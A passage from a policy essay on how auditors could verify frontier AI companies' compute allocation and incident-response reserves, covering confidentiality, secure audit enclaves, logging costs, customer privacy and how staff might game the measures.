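Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret, because a rival could learn from the compute shares how much a company is investing in its next model. OpenAI has nevertheless published comparable information, namely internal measurements of how well its models predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that these would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

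A rival would learn less about a company's models from delivery times, but an attacker could use them. A company that admits its responders waited two days for chips in June shows intruders that its reserve may be weak. The company could give the auditor the details at once and publish them after it has fixed the fault and passed another drill. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less essential than verification by the auditor.

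Auditors would then need to see confidential records without disclosing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits with deep but secure access to non-public information, and distinguishes four levels of assurance. AVERI, an auditing organisation that has examined DeepMind without taking payment, uses a controlled environment it calls an enclave. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that one of AVERI's writers describes the enclave as a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing".

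METR has already worked with such records. From August to October 2026, it studied the pace of progress at Anthropic using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and staff interviews, according to Globaia. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the recent speedup. Timing requests for chips should be simpler than that analysis.

Logging is probably affordable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates the feasibility of tracking how companies allocate compute as moderate to high, because they probably already track it closely to control costs and plan their data centres. Sorting the uses into categories is harder, because billing records may not include the purpose of each job.

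The performance measures cost even less, apart from the drills. If the example developer uses 2,000 GPUs for two hours in each of four drills a year, the drills take 16,000 GPU-hours, which cost 40,000 dollars at its own rate or about 274,000 dollars at the price customers might have paid. The auditor's salary could easily be higher. A government willing to impose harsh penalties might manage with less auditing, since the AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers could then be enough to verify how companies allocate compute.

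Customer privacy is a bigger problem for the full accounting scheme. Dean and Larsen want companies to keep transcripts of inference jobs, except for customers whose contracts forbid the company to store their requests. For those customers, the auditor would see the access key, the model, the time and the number of tokens, but not the text. This protects confidentiality but makes the jobs harder to classify. An auditor who only checks whether a reservation worked can avoid most of this conflict, because delivery times contain no customer text. Testing the monitors may require real transcripts, which the auditor can read inside the company, or the auditor can use invented ones instead.

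### Staff who work to the measure

Any measure that affects budgets or reputations will change how staff behave. A target for the safety share encourages them to relabel projects as safety work. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest definition that would prevent this is one that counts all of a company's work as capability work. Under that definition, however, a company would get no credit for doing more safety research.

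Staff can still game the performance measures, even though these don't depend on such definitions. A manager whose bonus depends on delivery times might discourage the incident team from asking for chips when the cluster is full. Engineers who know a drill is coming can clear the machines the day before. Testers may cut a test plan in half, finish what remains, and report the test as complete.

Separating the people who are measured from those who measure them would prevent much of this. The incident team should record when it makes each request, and the scheduler's log should record when the compute is delivered, so that discrepancies are easy to spot. The auditor should decide when to hold drills, and include nights, holidays and the week of a major launch. Embedded evaluators are well placed to run the drills. One of them could ask the duty officer in person for 2,000 GPUs on a busy afternoon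 and time the delivery.
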